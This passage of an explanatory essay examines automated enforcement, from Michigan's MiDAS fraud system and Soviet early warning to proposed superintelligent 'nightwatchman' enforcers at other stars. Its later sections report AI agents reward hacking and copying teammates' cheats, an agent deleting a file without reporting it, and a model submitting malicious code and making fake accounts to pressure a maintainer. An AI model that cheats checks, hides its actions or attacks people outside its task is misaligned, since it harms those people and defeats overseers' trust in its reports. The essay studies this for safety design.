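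This delay arose because Michigan had too few people to deal with the objections, not because of distance. Gilman writes that the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered, and FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. A review on Earth of a decision on Mars would need at most 45 minutes of signal travel, except during a conjunction, but a shortage of reviewers could delay it much longer. The parties to an agreement on Mars should therefore limit how many actions a controller may take before reviewers have dealt with the earlier ones.

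The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. When it finished its review two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In February 2019 it was still looking for about 500 people who had not collected their refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

Refunds could not repair all the harm. People lost homes and jobs, and the state had filed and later dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The number of bankruptcies is uncertain. Gilman gives it as more than a thousand in one passage and over 11,000 in another.

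The lawsuits lasted longer than the system had:

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *Zynda* | In 2017 the state agreed to stop automated fraud findings and have people review each accusation |
| *Bauserman* | $20 million from the state, with final approval in January 2024 |
| *Cahoo* | $120,000 from one contractor and $60,000 from another, in 2024 |
| *Saunders*, about people made to repay before their appeals were decided | $55 million from the state, still awaiting approval in April 2025 |

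About 3,000 people share the $20 million settlement, an average of almost $6,700 each (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency accepts that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people. But the settlement covers only those who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, 2023, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*).

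### Petrov and the five missiles

A wrongful penalty for fraud can at least be partly refunded. Nuclear early warning is the extreme case because the decision can't wait, and neither responding to a false alarm nor missing a real attack can be undone.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

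Years later, Petrov gave journalists reasons that followed the arithmetic of rare breaches. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely to begin with, and he expected an attacker to launch hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was also new, and he did not trust it. Independent ground radars showed nothing, although missiles would have needed several more minutes to rise above their horizon. The four later alarms added little to the first, because the same reflection had produced all five.

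The false alarm is well documented, and Petrov's former commander, General Yury Votintsev, described it publicly in the 1990s. Whether Petrov prevented a war is disputed. He had no power to order a launch, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm too. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said no launch decision could have rested on a single warning system. The mission had an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done with a few minutes to decide.

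Petrov later called his decision a 50-50 guess. His success is weak evidence that human reviewers generally guess right, because people remember the alarm that a human judged correctly. But he was an engineer who understood how the satellites could fail, which is a good qualification for anyone reviewing a controller's alarms.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, and the journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), describe the conditions for a launch. The General Staff first had to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there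 had been explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire command rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The command rockets are well documented, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Sources disagree about whether a human had to make the final decision to launch. The American analyst Bruce Blair brought the system to wide attention in 1993 as a "doomsday machine", and some former Soviet officials described a version that could launch without any human decision. By Hoffman's account, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it. Yarynich also insisted that people made the final decision. Even if he was right, it is unclear how much the crew had left to decide, because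 once they saw every condition met, they might have treated the launch as the next item on a checklist.

An outpost could use the same structure for less terrible purposes. For example, it might let resident judges order a severe measure only if Earth had activated the arrangement beforehand, two independent sensors had registered a breach and the link to Earth was down. On Mars, however, the link is down for about two weeks at every conjunction, so a dead link should never count as evidence of a breach.

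### When to act before review

Let *p* be the probability that a breach is real, *H* the harm done while waiting for review if it is real, and *F* the harm of acting if it is not. Waiting then costs *pH* on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*)*F*. It is better to act if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *p*(*F* + *H*) > *F*, so the rule is to act if

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*)

The controller should be more than 50% sure before it acts if acting wrongly and waiting do equal harm, and more than 90% sure if acting wrongly does nine times as much harm as waiting.

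Under this rule and with the earlier figures, an alarm from a single sensor, with *p* at 9%, justifies a measure only if *F* is less than about a tenth of *H*. If two independent sensors agree, *p* is 91% and *F* can be almost ten times *H*.

The table applies the rule to the ice quota, with a 30-day review. The bond and the value of the dock come from the earlier examples, and the other amounts are invented.

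| Measure taken before review | Harm if wrongful (*F*) | Harm it prevents if the breach is real (*H*) | Act if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the bond | $10,000 | $12.8 million | 0.1% |
| Slowing the pump | $25,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| Closing the dock to export cargo | $2 million | $500,000 | 80% |
| Paying the frozen bond into the common fund | $12.8 million | Nothing more | 100% |

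One alarm is enough to freeze the bond, and two agreeing alarms are enough to also slow the pump and close the dock. No alarm justifies paying out the bond before review, because the company can't withdraw a frozen bond and paying it out early wouldn't prevent further harm.

This is why reversible holds should come first and irreversible measures last. Reviewers can lift a hold, which keeps *F* small, and the hold often prevents most of the harm. Any harsher measure then has to be justified by the additional harm it prevents. If it is also irreversible, a late review can't reduce the damage.

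Locking a probe's rocket can be justified even when the evidence is thin. A wrongful hold might make the operator wait 27 months for the next chance to fly from Mars to Jupiter. If that delay costs $200 million and the parties value an uncontaminated Europa at $20 billion, a hold is justified when the probability of contamination exceeds about 1%.

It may also be possible to lower *H* in advance. Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who doubted a warning could wait if they knew that retaliation would remain possible. A full reserve tank also lets a crew wait when a neighbour may have closed a valve, and it is much safer than Perimeter.

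### Objections to waiting for people

The rule assumes that someone can quantify *F* and *H*, but the two harms fall on different companies. The American company will exaggerate the harm of waiting, and the Luxembourg company will exaggerate the harm of a wrongful hold. They should agree on the figures before either knows which side of a dispute it will be on.

Waiting for review can also do harm. If excess pumping costs the neighbour $100,000 a month, an hour's wait for an answer from Earth costs almost nothing, but 18 days without contact cost $60,000. Suppose wrongly stopping a plant costs $25,000 however long it stays off. If the wait is one day, the controller should stop the plant only when the probability of a breach is at least 88%, but if the wait is 18 days, 29% is enough. A gap in communication can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence. This does not hold for measures such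 as slowing a pump, whose harm grows with time as fast as the harm of waiting.

A stronger objection is that human review may not be worth waiting for, because people also make mistakes. One safety officer destroyed a sound rocket because of corrupted tracking data. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the unemployment agency's decisions of all kinds, according to the Talent Investment Agency.

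People also tend to defer to machines, and procedures can encourage them to. CSG, a consulting firm that advised Michigan, recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one. But its plan required a manager's approval whenever an examiner disagreed with the computer, so agreeing would have been less work.

Reviewers can judge more independently if they examine the raw readings and write down their own verdict before learning what the controller decided. The parties could also mix in invented cases with known answers to measure how often reviewers approve plainly wrong decisions. If reviewers approve nearly everything, waiting for them only adds delay, and the money for review would be better spent on another sensor.

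### When two enforcers react to each other

If the ice companies can't agree on a joint controller, each might install its own. Suppose one controller acts on a false alarm and cuts the neighbour's water supply by 10 litres an hour. The neighbour's controller correctly detects interference and makes a cut of its own, which the first controller records as a new breach. Both controllers are following their rules, and the dispute continues even though neither company has cheated.

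Whether the exchange fades or escalates depends on the size of each retaliatory cut relative to the cut before it. If each is 80% of the previous one, the tenth retaliatory cut is about 1 litre an hour and the exchange fades. If each is 120%, the tenth is 62 litres an hour. At one cut a minute, the tenth comes after ten minutes, while an order from Earth would take at least 37 minutes in the earlier example.

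Something similar happened to two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one seller kept resetting its price for a textbook on flies to about 1.27 times the other's, while the other kept resetting its own to 0.998 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and one reached more than $23 million before anybody stepped in. No one bought the book, so no one lost anything.

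In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) warn that self-learning systems in orbit could behave unexpectedly and escalate a conflict that nobody intended. They also accept the case for autonomy, because a weapon aimed at a satellite in low orbit may leave only minutes to respond.

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* makes a similar case for a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, but cites a "massive light-time delay" as the cause. A signal takes only about an eighth of a second to travel the 36,000 kilometres to that orbit. Most of the delay comes from getting people to approve a response.

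Designers can prevent a runaway exchange by making each response smaller than the action that triggered it and capping the total. The controllers could also label their actions as enforcement, so that the other side's controller sends an objection to a human reviewer instead of retaliating. After two exchanges, both controllers could return to the previous day's settings and call the residents. A cheat might provoke two exchanges on purpose to escape a hold, so the reset should leave frozen bonds frozen. A single joint controller avoids such exchanges.

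### Who answers for the damage

Several parties contributed to Michigan's errors. The agency wrote the logic trees, FAST Enterprises programmed them, and CSG managed the project. The District Court found the links between the two contractors and the claimants' losses close enough for a lawsuit to continue, but the contractors paid only $180,000 between them. Two of the agency's supervisors paid nothing. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

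Nearly all the compensation therefore came from the state, and it took years to establish that the state could owe any. Bauserman sued in September 2015. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court decided, by four votes to three, that the state can owe damages for violating its constitution if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have applied an older test and allowed no damages in this case.

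An agreement on Mars could avoid a similar dispute by naming in advance who pays. The body that runs the controller could compensate any company it wrongly holds, without requiring proof of carelessness, and then recover the money from whoever supplied a bad meter or false data. With two independent sensors, hourly checks of both pumps would produce fewer than two wrongful holds a year, costing about $44,000 at the table's figure of $25,000 per hold. With only one sensor, each pump would have a false alarm about every four days. Since each hold lasts 30 days, both pumps would be on hold almost permanently, and the body would have to pay about $600,000 a year, which would give it a strong reason to buy a second sensor.

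Late review also requires a record of what the controller knew at the time. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* asks for three kinds:

- What the system observed, and how confident it was. This lets a reviewer distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data.
- Which options it considered and how it scored them.
- Which version of the model was running.

The same article calls for a named authority that can override a decision and answer for it. It also warns that an explanation written afterwards by a second model may be plausible but untrue. The controller should not be able to edit its own record, since AI agents do not always report their actions accurately.

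Even a crude log can show whether a person or the system made a decision. An agency witness testified that a human examiner had found another Michigan claimant, Kristen Mendyk, guilty of fraud. But the system's log had the word "batch", its mark for an automatic step, next to decisions made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### The UN debate on human control

At the United Nations, governments are discussing a related question about autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus.

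On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

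A controller that closes a valve is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so even a binding weapons treaty might not apply to it. A machine at Mars that could disable or destroy another company's spacecraft would be much closer to being one. Neither has its own rules yet. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found in 2025 that no legally binding rules explicitly dealt with the use of AI in space, and the November decision does not create any.

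"Meaningful human control" could also mean several things at an outpost. It might require a person to approve each action, to watch the machine and be able to stop it, or only to write its rules and review its decisions later. Michigan adopted an early version of the first option in a 2017 law that requires people to take part in fraud findings, though claimants are still suing over whether the agency has kept its promises in the *Zynda* settlement. If a future treaty required human approval for every use of force, the person approving a machine's defense of a spacecraft against a collision an hour away would usually have to be at Mars.

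## Proposals for AI enforcers in every star system

An enforcer at another star could not wait for approval from Earth. Even from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, a question and its answer would take 8.4 years, and an inspector would take far longer to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes an enforcer that needs no answers from Earth and no visits from inspectors.

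The essay proposes placing a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, on every probe sent to settle another star. This "nightwatchman" would have enough power to enforce a few rules on the colony for as long as colonies can affect each other. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little besides protecting people and property and enforcing contracts. The essay develops a remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, that such an AI could stop colonies from seizing others' resources.

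### Why punishment fails between the stars

Forethought points out that if an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies may not hear of it for millions of years, and each would then rather strengthen its own defences than fight a distant war.

Contracts have the same problem. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run "hedonium", computation designed to produce as much happiness as possible, because Andy in the Andromeda galaxy wants more of it to exist. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl looks much like one running hedonium, so Earl can't easily check which one Andy is running. If Earl learns that Andy has cheated, the news is 2 million years old, and Earl has been running hedonium all that time. Under the deterrence condition derived earlier, a penalty equal to the gain would deter Andy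 only if his discount rate were below about 0.00004% a year.

The proposal also covers neighbouring stars, where punishment from a distance could work. If a colony at Proxima broke a trade agreement, Earth could stop sending it scientific data and designs by radio, and the colony would feel the loss 8.4 years after the breach. At a discount rate of 10%, that would deter the breach if the loss were at least 1.3 times the gain. Punishment between stars therefore fails only when the distance is very large, the colony needs nothing from its neighbours, or the harm is permanent.

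Forethought's main argument is about permanent harm. It grants that defence may turn out to be easier than attack, so that each star system could protect itself. Even then, one reckless colony could harm all the others in three ways:

- It could race to claim empty stars and waste their energy on faster and faster probes, which the economist Robin Hanson has called burning the cosmic commons.
- It could destroy everything within reach. The standard example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter on the way. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate that there is about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.
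- It could create suffering on an enormous scale, behind defences that nobody else could break.

If a colony could trigger vacuum decay, a person or machine already there would have to prevent it, as with the unsterilized probe to Europa. Nobody would be left to punish the colony afterward, and a warning would travel no faster than the destruction.

### What the nightwatchman would do

The design has six parts:

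1. Before a probe leaves the solar system, its builders install a nightwatchman. Slow probes, and probes that can't copy themselves, could probably go without one. A nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with a fast colony, or might arrive too weak to control it.
2. At the new star, the nightwatchman keeps what Forethought calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that nobody in the colony can ever defeat it. To keep this advantage it may have to monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligent AI.
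3. It lets no further probe leave without a copy of itself, and stops probes that break limits on racing.
4. It enforces a short code: respect property, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical suffering. The colonists otherwise govern themselves.
5. If parties in different star systems ask it to, it monitors and enforces their contracts. It might also collect taxes for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens.
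6. It accepts new rules from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote, much as the ice controller accepts signed updates.

The fifth part would solve Earl's problem. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers directly and act if he stopped running the copies. Earl would never need to hear about it, but he would have to trust that the distant machine still works like the one at home.

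Most of the difficulty lies in the second part. A lock on a single rocket can enforce the ban on launches to Europa, because an outpost on Mars has few rockets and can't easily build more. But a colony with its own factories could build a rocket without a lock. The nightwatchman must therefore be able to find and stop any factory that might do so, which takes far more power than one would expect from its short code.

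The third part leaves almost no room for mistakes. Suppose one probe escapes without a nightwatchman, and its colony and every later one each starts a new colony every 1,000 years. After 10,000 years, more than a thousand colonies would have no enforcer.

### Keeping a goal unchanged for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the fullest technical case that a machine could follow the same goal for very long periods. It argues that once AI can do everything a human can, people could build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

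Storing the goal reliably is relatively easy. A computer can keep several copies of each bit, compare them at regular intervals and restore any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between two comparisons, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 3 million with seven. Other error-correcting codes need much less extra storage. Calculations can be protected in a similar way by having several processors perform each step and using the most common result in the next step. The number of processors per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long calculations remain practical.

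These methods work only if the data is digital and errors occur independently. A meteorite that hit the computer would destroy every copy inside it at once, so the institution also has to store copies in many places.

Following the goal is harder. An enforcer has to learn about its surroundings, and learning may change how it interprets its goal even if every bit is stored correctly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies for this "value drift":

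- For an important decision, the institution starts fresh copies of the original AI, which have had no time to drift. It gives each copy the evidence in a different order and compares their answers.
- Less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned more, and test them in simulated crises.
- If a subject keeps producing disagreement between copies, the institution avoids it. In the extreme case it would halt philosophy, or even all technological progress.

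They admit that they can't rule out every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years unless aliens interfere.

Two of their assumptions fit the nightwatchman badly. First, they assume that the institution needs only AI of about human ability, which is easier to align (to make reliably pursue the intended goal) than something smarter. The nightwatchman is meant to be superintelligent, so it would be harder to align. Second, they assume that the institution already dominates everyone militarily and economically, and they note that it might have to prohibit any AI better than its own to stay ahead. A nightwatchman might likewise have to restrict a colony's AI research permanently, although nothing in the short code forbids such research.

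Finnveden and colleagues would prefer one central source to interpret a complicated goal, so that other systems could ask it about unclear cases. The distance between stars removes this safeguard too, so each nightwatchman would have to interpret "astronomical suffering" by itself. Copies could come to disagree, and would need a procedure, set before departure, for settling their differences if they ever met.

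An experiment with current AI agents casts doubt on using AI copies to check each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and some cheated to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, though agents rarely cheated when working alone. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

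These agents were solving set tasks, and a nightwatchman would be a very different machine. But the result shows how easily AI systems stop being independent when they read each other's work, and the calculation for seven copies depends on independence. It also supports using fresh copies, which have not seen anyone cheat. Each copy should give its verdict before seeing the others', as human reviewers should.

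### Colonies that can't report home

Updates would reach star systems within the Milky Way, but late. Some updates sent beyond our small group of galaxies would never arrive, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Light that leaves Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.6 billion light-years.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance as a budget. A probe that travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance *R* uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, which is how far light would have gone in the same time. Every later signal between the colony and home uses up another *R*. A colony can therefore exchange *n* signals in turn with home, starting with its own first report, only if

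*R*/*v* + *nR* ≤ 16.6 billion light-years

If settlers spread evenly in all directions, the share of the final volume for which this holds is 1/(1 + *nv*)³.

| Speed of expansion | Share that can send a report home | Share that can report and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the speed of light | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Close to the speed of light | 12.5% | 3.7% |

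A colony that can't report home can still receive rules for a while. An update reaches a galaxy at distance *R* if it leaves before the distance light can still cover falls to *R*. For a galaxy 8.3 billion light-years away, the last useful update would leave about 12 billion years from now. For the most distant galaxies that a probe could reach at 99% of the speed of light, it would have to leave no more than about 170 million years after the probe. After these deadlines, nobody at home could change the rules in those galaxies, even to correct a mistake.

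The "legitimate authority" is hard to justify. If settlers travel at close to the speed of light, colonies in seven eighths of the settled volume could receive rules from home but could never send back a vote. Voting would be slow even inside the Milky Way, where collecting ballots from the far side and announcing the result could take more than 100,000 years. Forethought expects few urgent updates to be needed, because scientists would probably know all the ways to destroy the universe before anyone left. The nightwatchmen would then depend even more on the first version of the code being correct.

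### One design or a thousand

Forethought asks for "100% reliability". A footnote relaxes this to well below one expected failure across all civilizations and the whole future.

Suppose there are 1,000 star systems and every nightwatchman design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw. If each system has its own design and the flaws are independent, the chance that no design has a fatal flaw is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If all 1,000 use the same design, the chance is 99.9%, but a flaw would affect every system.

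| Number of designs | Chance that no system fails | Systems that fail if one design is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1 |

Every row has the same expected number of failed systems, which is one. The best row depends on what a failure does. If a single unguarded colony could destroy the universe, one failure is as bad as a thousand, and all the systems should share the design that people have tested most. If the danger is cruelty confined to one star system, a thousand failures are a thousand times as bad as one, and using different designs prevents the worst outcome without increasing the expected harm. Forethought's code is meant to prevent both dangers, but no choice is best for both.

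Voting would partly solve this problem. Every star system could carry the same three AI designs and act on the decision of any two, like the three rocket safety units described earlier. If the designs' flaws are independent, the chance of failure would fall to about 3 in a million. But if a tenth of all flaws are common to every design, for example because the developers used similar training methods, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000. The three AIs would also have to be unable to attack or persuade each other.

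This proposal would involve far more than a thousand systems, since the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars. If every star had a nightwatchman and they failed independently, keeping the expected number of failures to 0.01 would require each to have at most a 1 in 10 trillion chance of failing over its entire working life. Showing this by testing alone, with the confidence NASA requires for rocket safety systems, would take about 30 trillion successful trials. Using identical copies wouldn't entirely avoid the problem, because each copy would still face different accidents and different colonists.

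Forethought hopes to use formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. This works well for a rule such as "never accept an update without enough valid signatures", but it can't show that the specification describes suffering correctly.

### Lock-in, surveillance and capture

Forethought calls the proposal "a lock-in event" and discusses the danger at length. A broad code that is hard to change could stop moral progress forever, but a short code that is easy to change leaves loopholes, and rogue groups could rewrite it. Forethought proposes choosing the code only after long reflection and keeping it as short as possible. It adds that other proposals, such as having one wise AI in each system make every important decision, would lock in more.

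Even this code settles a great deal, because a rule that protects property also protects whatever division of the stars the founders choose. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, which is hard to reconcile with an enforcer that nobody can defeat. The nightwatchman essay suggests that the machines could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every accessible star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. A disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to others, but the essay acknowledges that nothing would prevent suffering within that galaxy. The shutdown would also be billions of years away, so the arrangement would be effectively permanent for the people living before it.

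A nightwatchman would need extensive surveillance to detect secret weapons, unauthorized probes and attempts to disable it, and Forethought thinks it might have to monitor every large industrial site. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that a dominant institution could afford an AI to watch every person, since computing power similar to a human brain's already cost only about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. Because cost would not limit the surveillance, only the nightwatchman's own rules would protect people's privacy.

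The nightwatchman would also make false accusations. Real attempts to destroy the universe would be so rare that, even if the nightwatchman were accurate, most projects it flagged would be innocent, as with the ice controller. Nobody on Earth could review these cases in time. The nightwatchman should therefore pause a suspect project rather than destroy it, and let people in the colony examine the evidence.

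Forethought replies that engineers will probably be able to build AI systems that provably do only what their instructions allow. The essay says of the proposal that, without such strong guarantees, "we would probably oppose it". The condition is reasonable, but it makes the proposal depend on a technology that doesn't exist.

If a local ruler captured a nightwatchman, that would be worse than having none, since the ruler would control a machine built to be stronger than everyone else in the system. Force would probably not work against a nightwatchman, but false sensor data or forged updates might. Unlike the ice controller, a nightwatchman could forbid anyone to practise on copies of it, though this would require still more surveillance. If all the copies were identical, the ruler could also radio the method to other systems. A warning sent at the same time would arrive with it, but would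 help only if the other nightwatchmen could repair the flaw at once.

The central authority is an even more attractive target, because whoever controls its signing keys can change the rules everywhere. Requiring signatures from many star systems would protect against a coup in any one of them, but an urgent update might then take thousands of years to approve.

### Staying home, waiting or self-rule

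Some writers conclude from the same dangers that people should not settle other stars at all. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that colonies would develop into different species and cultures, that no government could hold them together over such distances, and that each would live in fear of the others' weapons. Torres therefore thinks people should delay colonization as long as possible. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), objects even to settling the solar system. He argues that it would make catastrophic war and oppressive government more likely, partly because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it.

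A reliable nightwatchman would remove the main premise of Torres's argument, the absence of a common government, but it would not satisfy Deudney, since an undefeatable machine at every star would be an extreme case of the concentrated power he fears. If nobody can build a reliable nightwatchman, both arguments are stronger.

A ban on leaving the solar system is easier to enforce than a code at billions of stars, because all the launch sites are in one system, where signals take hours and inspectors can live nearby. But the ban would have to hold for as long as anyone could build a starship. If it had a 1% chance of failing each century, it would more likely than not fail within 7,000 years, and the first settlers to escape would have no enforcer with them.

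Hanson expects central authorities to forbid interstellar colonies for a different reason. Once colonists are out of reach, their descendants can change in ways the authority dislikes and may eventually return as rivals. Olson adds that an authority that cares only about its home galaxy gains nothing from colonies that can't send anything back. A nightwatchman would weaken Hanson's argument, because rulers could permit expansion without losing control. This may help expansion, but it would also let a bad government extend its rule to every star it could reach.

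Jordan Stone and Avi Parrack both want a system of governance in place before settlers leave. Parrack was reluctant to accept this view because he feared tyranny. Forethought credits him with an early version of its own idea, a "very robust and capable yet verifiably restrained system". Stone, who has catalogued possible threats to an entire galaxy, has also mentioned a more modest option, in which probes bring resources back to the solar system and nobody settles elsewhere.

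By Olson's distance budget, delaying departure by a million years would reduce the volume that settlers can eventually reach by only about 0.02%. In that time, people could test enforcers at outposts around the Sun, where help from Earth would still arrive within years. Such a delay would be difficult to arrange because everyone would have to wait, and whoever leaves first can claim the most.

The remaining alternative is to let each colony govern itself. If defence is easy, settlers can protect their own star, and the nightwatchman's property rule matters mainly for stars that nobody has reached. If vacuum decay and similar disasters are also impossible (Binder thinks vacuum decay probably is), the remaining reasons for a nightwatchman are to prevent wasteful racing and suffering. These are serious concerns, but a colony's cruelty would harm only the people and minds within it, while a flawed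 or captured set of nightwatchmen could oppress everyone. Self-rule therefore becomes more attractive as people grow more confident that no colony can destroy the others, and as they trust the enforcer less.

### Haqq-Misra's three tests

In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) proposes three tests for comparing ways to govern other star systems: whether they fit the Outer Space Treaty, whether states have accepted anything similar before, and whether they stay within hard limits of technology, politics and sustainability.

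| Proposal | Outer Space Treaty | Precedent | Hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nightwatchman at every star | Probably conflicts with the limits on military activity | Needs an authority above states | Nobody can build one yet |
| A ban on settlement | Conflicts with free access to space | Needs a treaty that every launching state accepts | Must hold for as long as anyone can launch |
| Self-rule | Conflicts with states' jurisdiction over their craft and crews | Needs no new authority | The colony must support itself |

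Article IV of the treaty reserves other worlds for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases and weapons tests there. A machine that nobody can defeat would almost certainly need weapons. Supporters could cite an exception for equipment "necessary for peaceful exploration", though Haqq-Misra notes that hardly any precedent shows whether defensive weapons qualify. But a nightwatchman might be the only way for governments to meet their duty of continuing supervision at another star.

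The proposal is weakest on precedent. Haqq-Misra expects the major spacefaring states to oppose any new organization with power over them. The United States, for example, has stayed out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because the convention created an international authority over seabed mining. He also expects states to reject compulsory sharing, which counts against the nightwatchman's optional taxes. No country that can launch its own spacecraft has joined the 1979 Moon Agreement, which calls for equitable sharing of the Moon's resources. Haqq-Misra calls these expectations a working hypothesis, and attitudes may change long before anyone can reach another star.

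The hard limits allow for future technology only if there is a plausible path to it from the present. *AI 2040* offers such a path for the politics, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and later negotiate over space. The path must include everyone, because a single country that launched without a nightwatchman could defeat the scheme.

### How reliable AI agents are in late 2026

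Today's AI agents break rules far more often than a nightwatchman could be allowed to. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. Faisal also describes an agent that was told to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

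The spread between models suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But at a rate of 0.8%, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks. Even if a nightwatchman only ever performed one task, its failure rate would have to be about 80 billion times lower to reach the 1 in 10 trillion calculated above.

Agents can also do serious harm without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the test in ten of the runs. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) investigated further, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer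 into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. An enforcer with this fault could explain its code perfectly and still break it, so questioning a nightwatchman before departure would be weak evidence of how it would later act.

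Newer models sometimes behave worse than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the 0.8% cheating rate, made unauthorized attacks more often than two older OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other companies, so nightwatchmen from three rival developers might still share a flaw that a vote among them would not correct.
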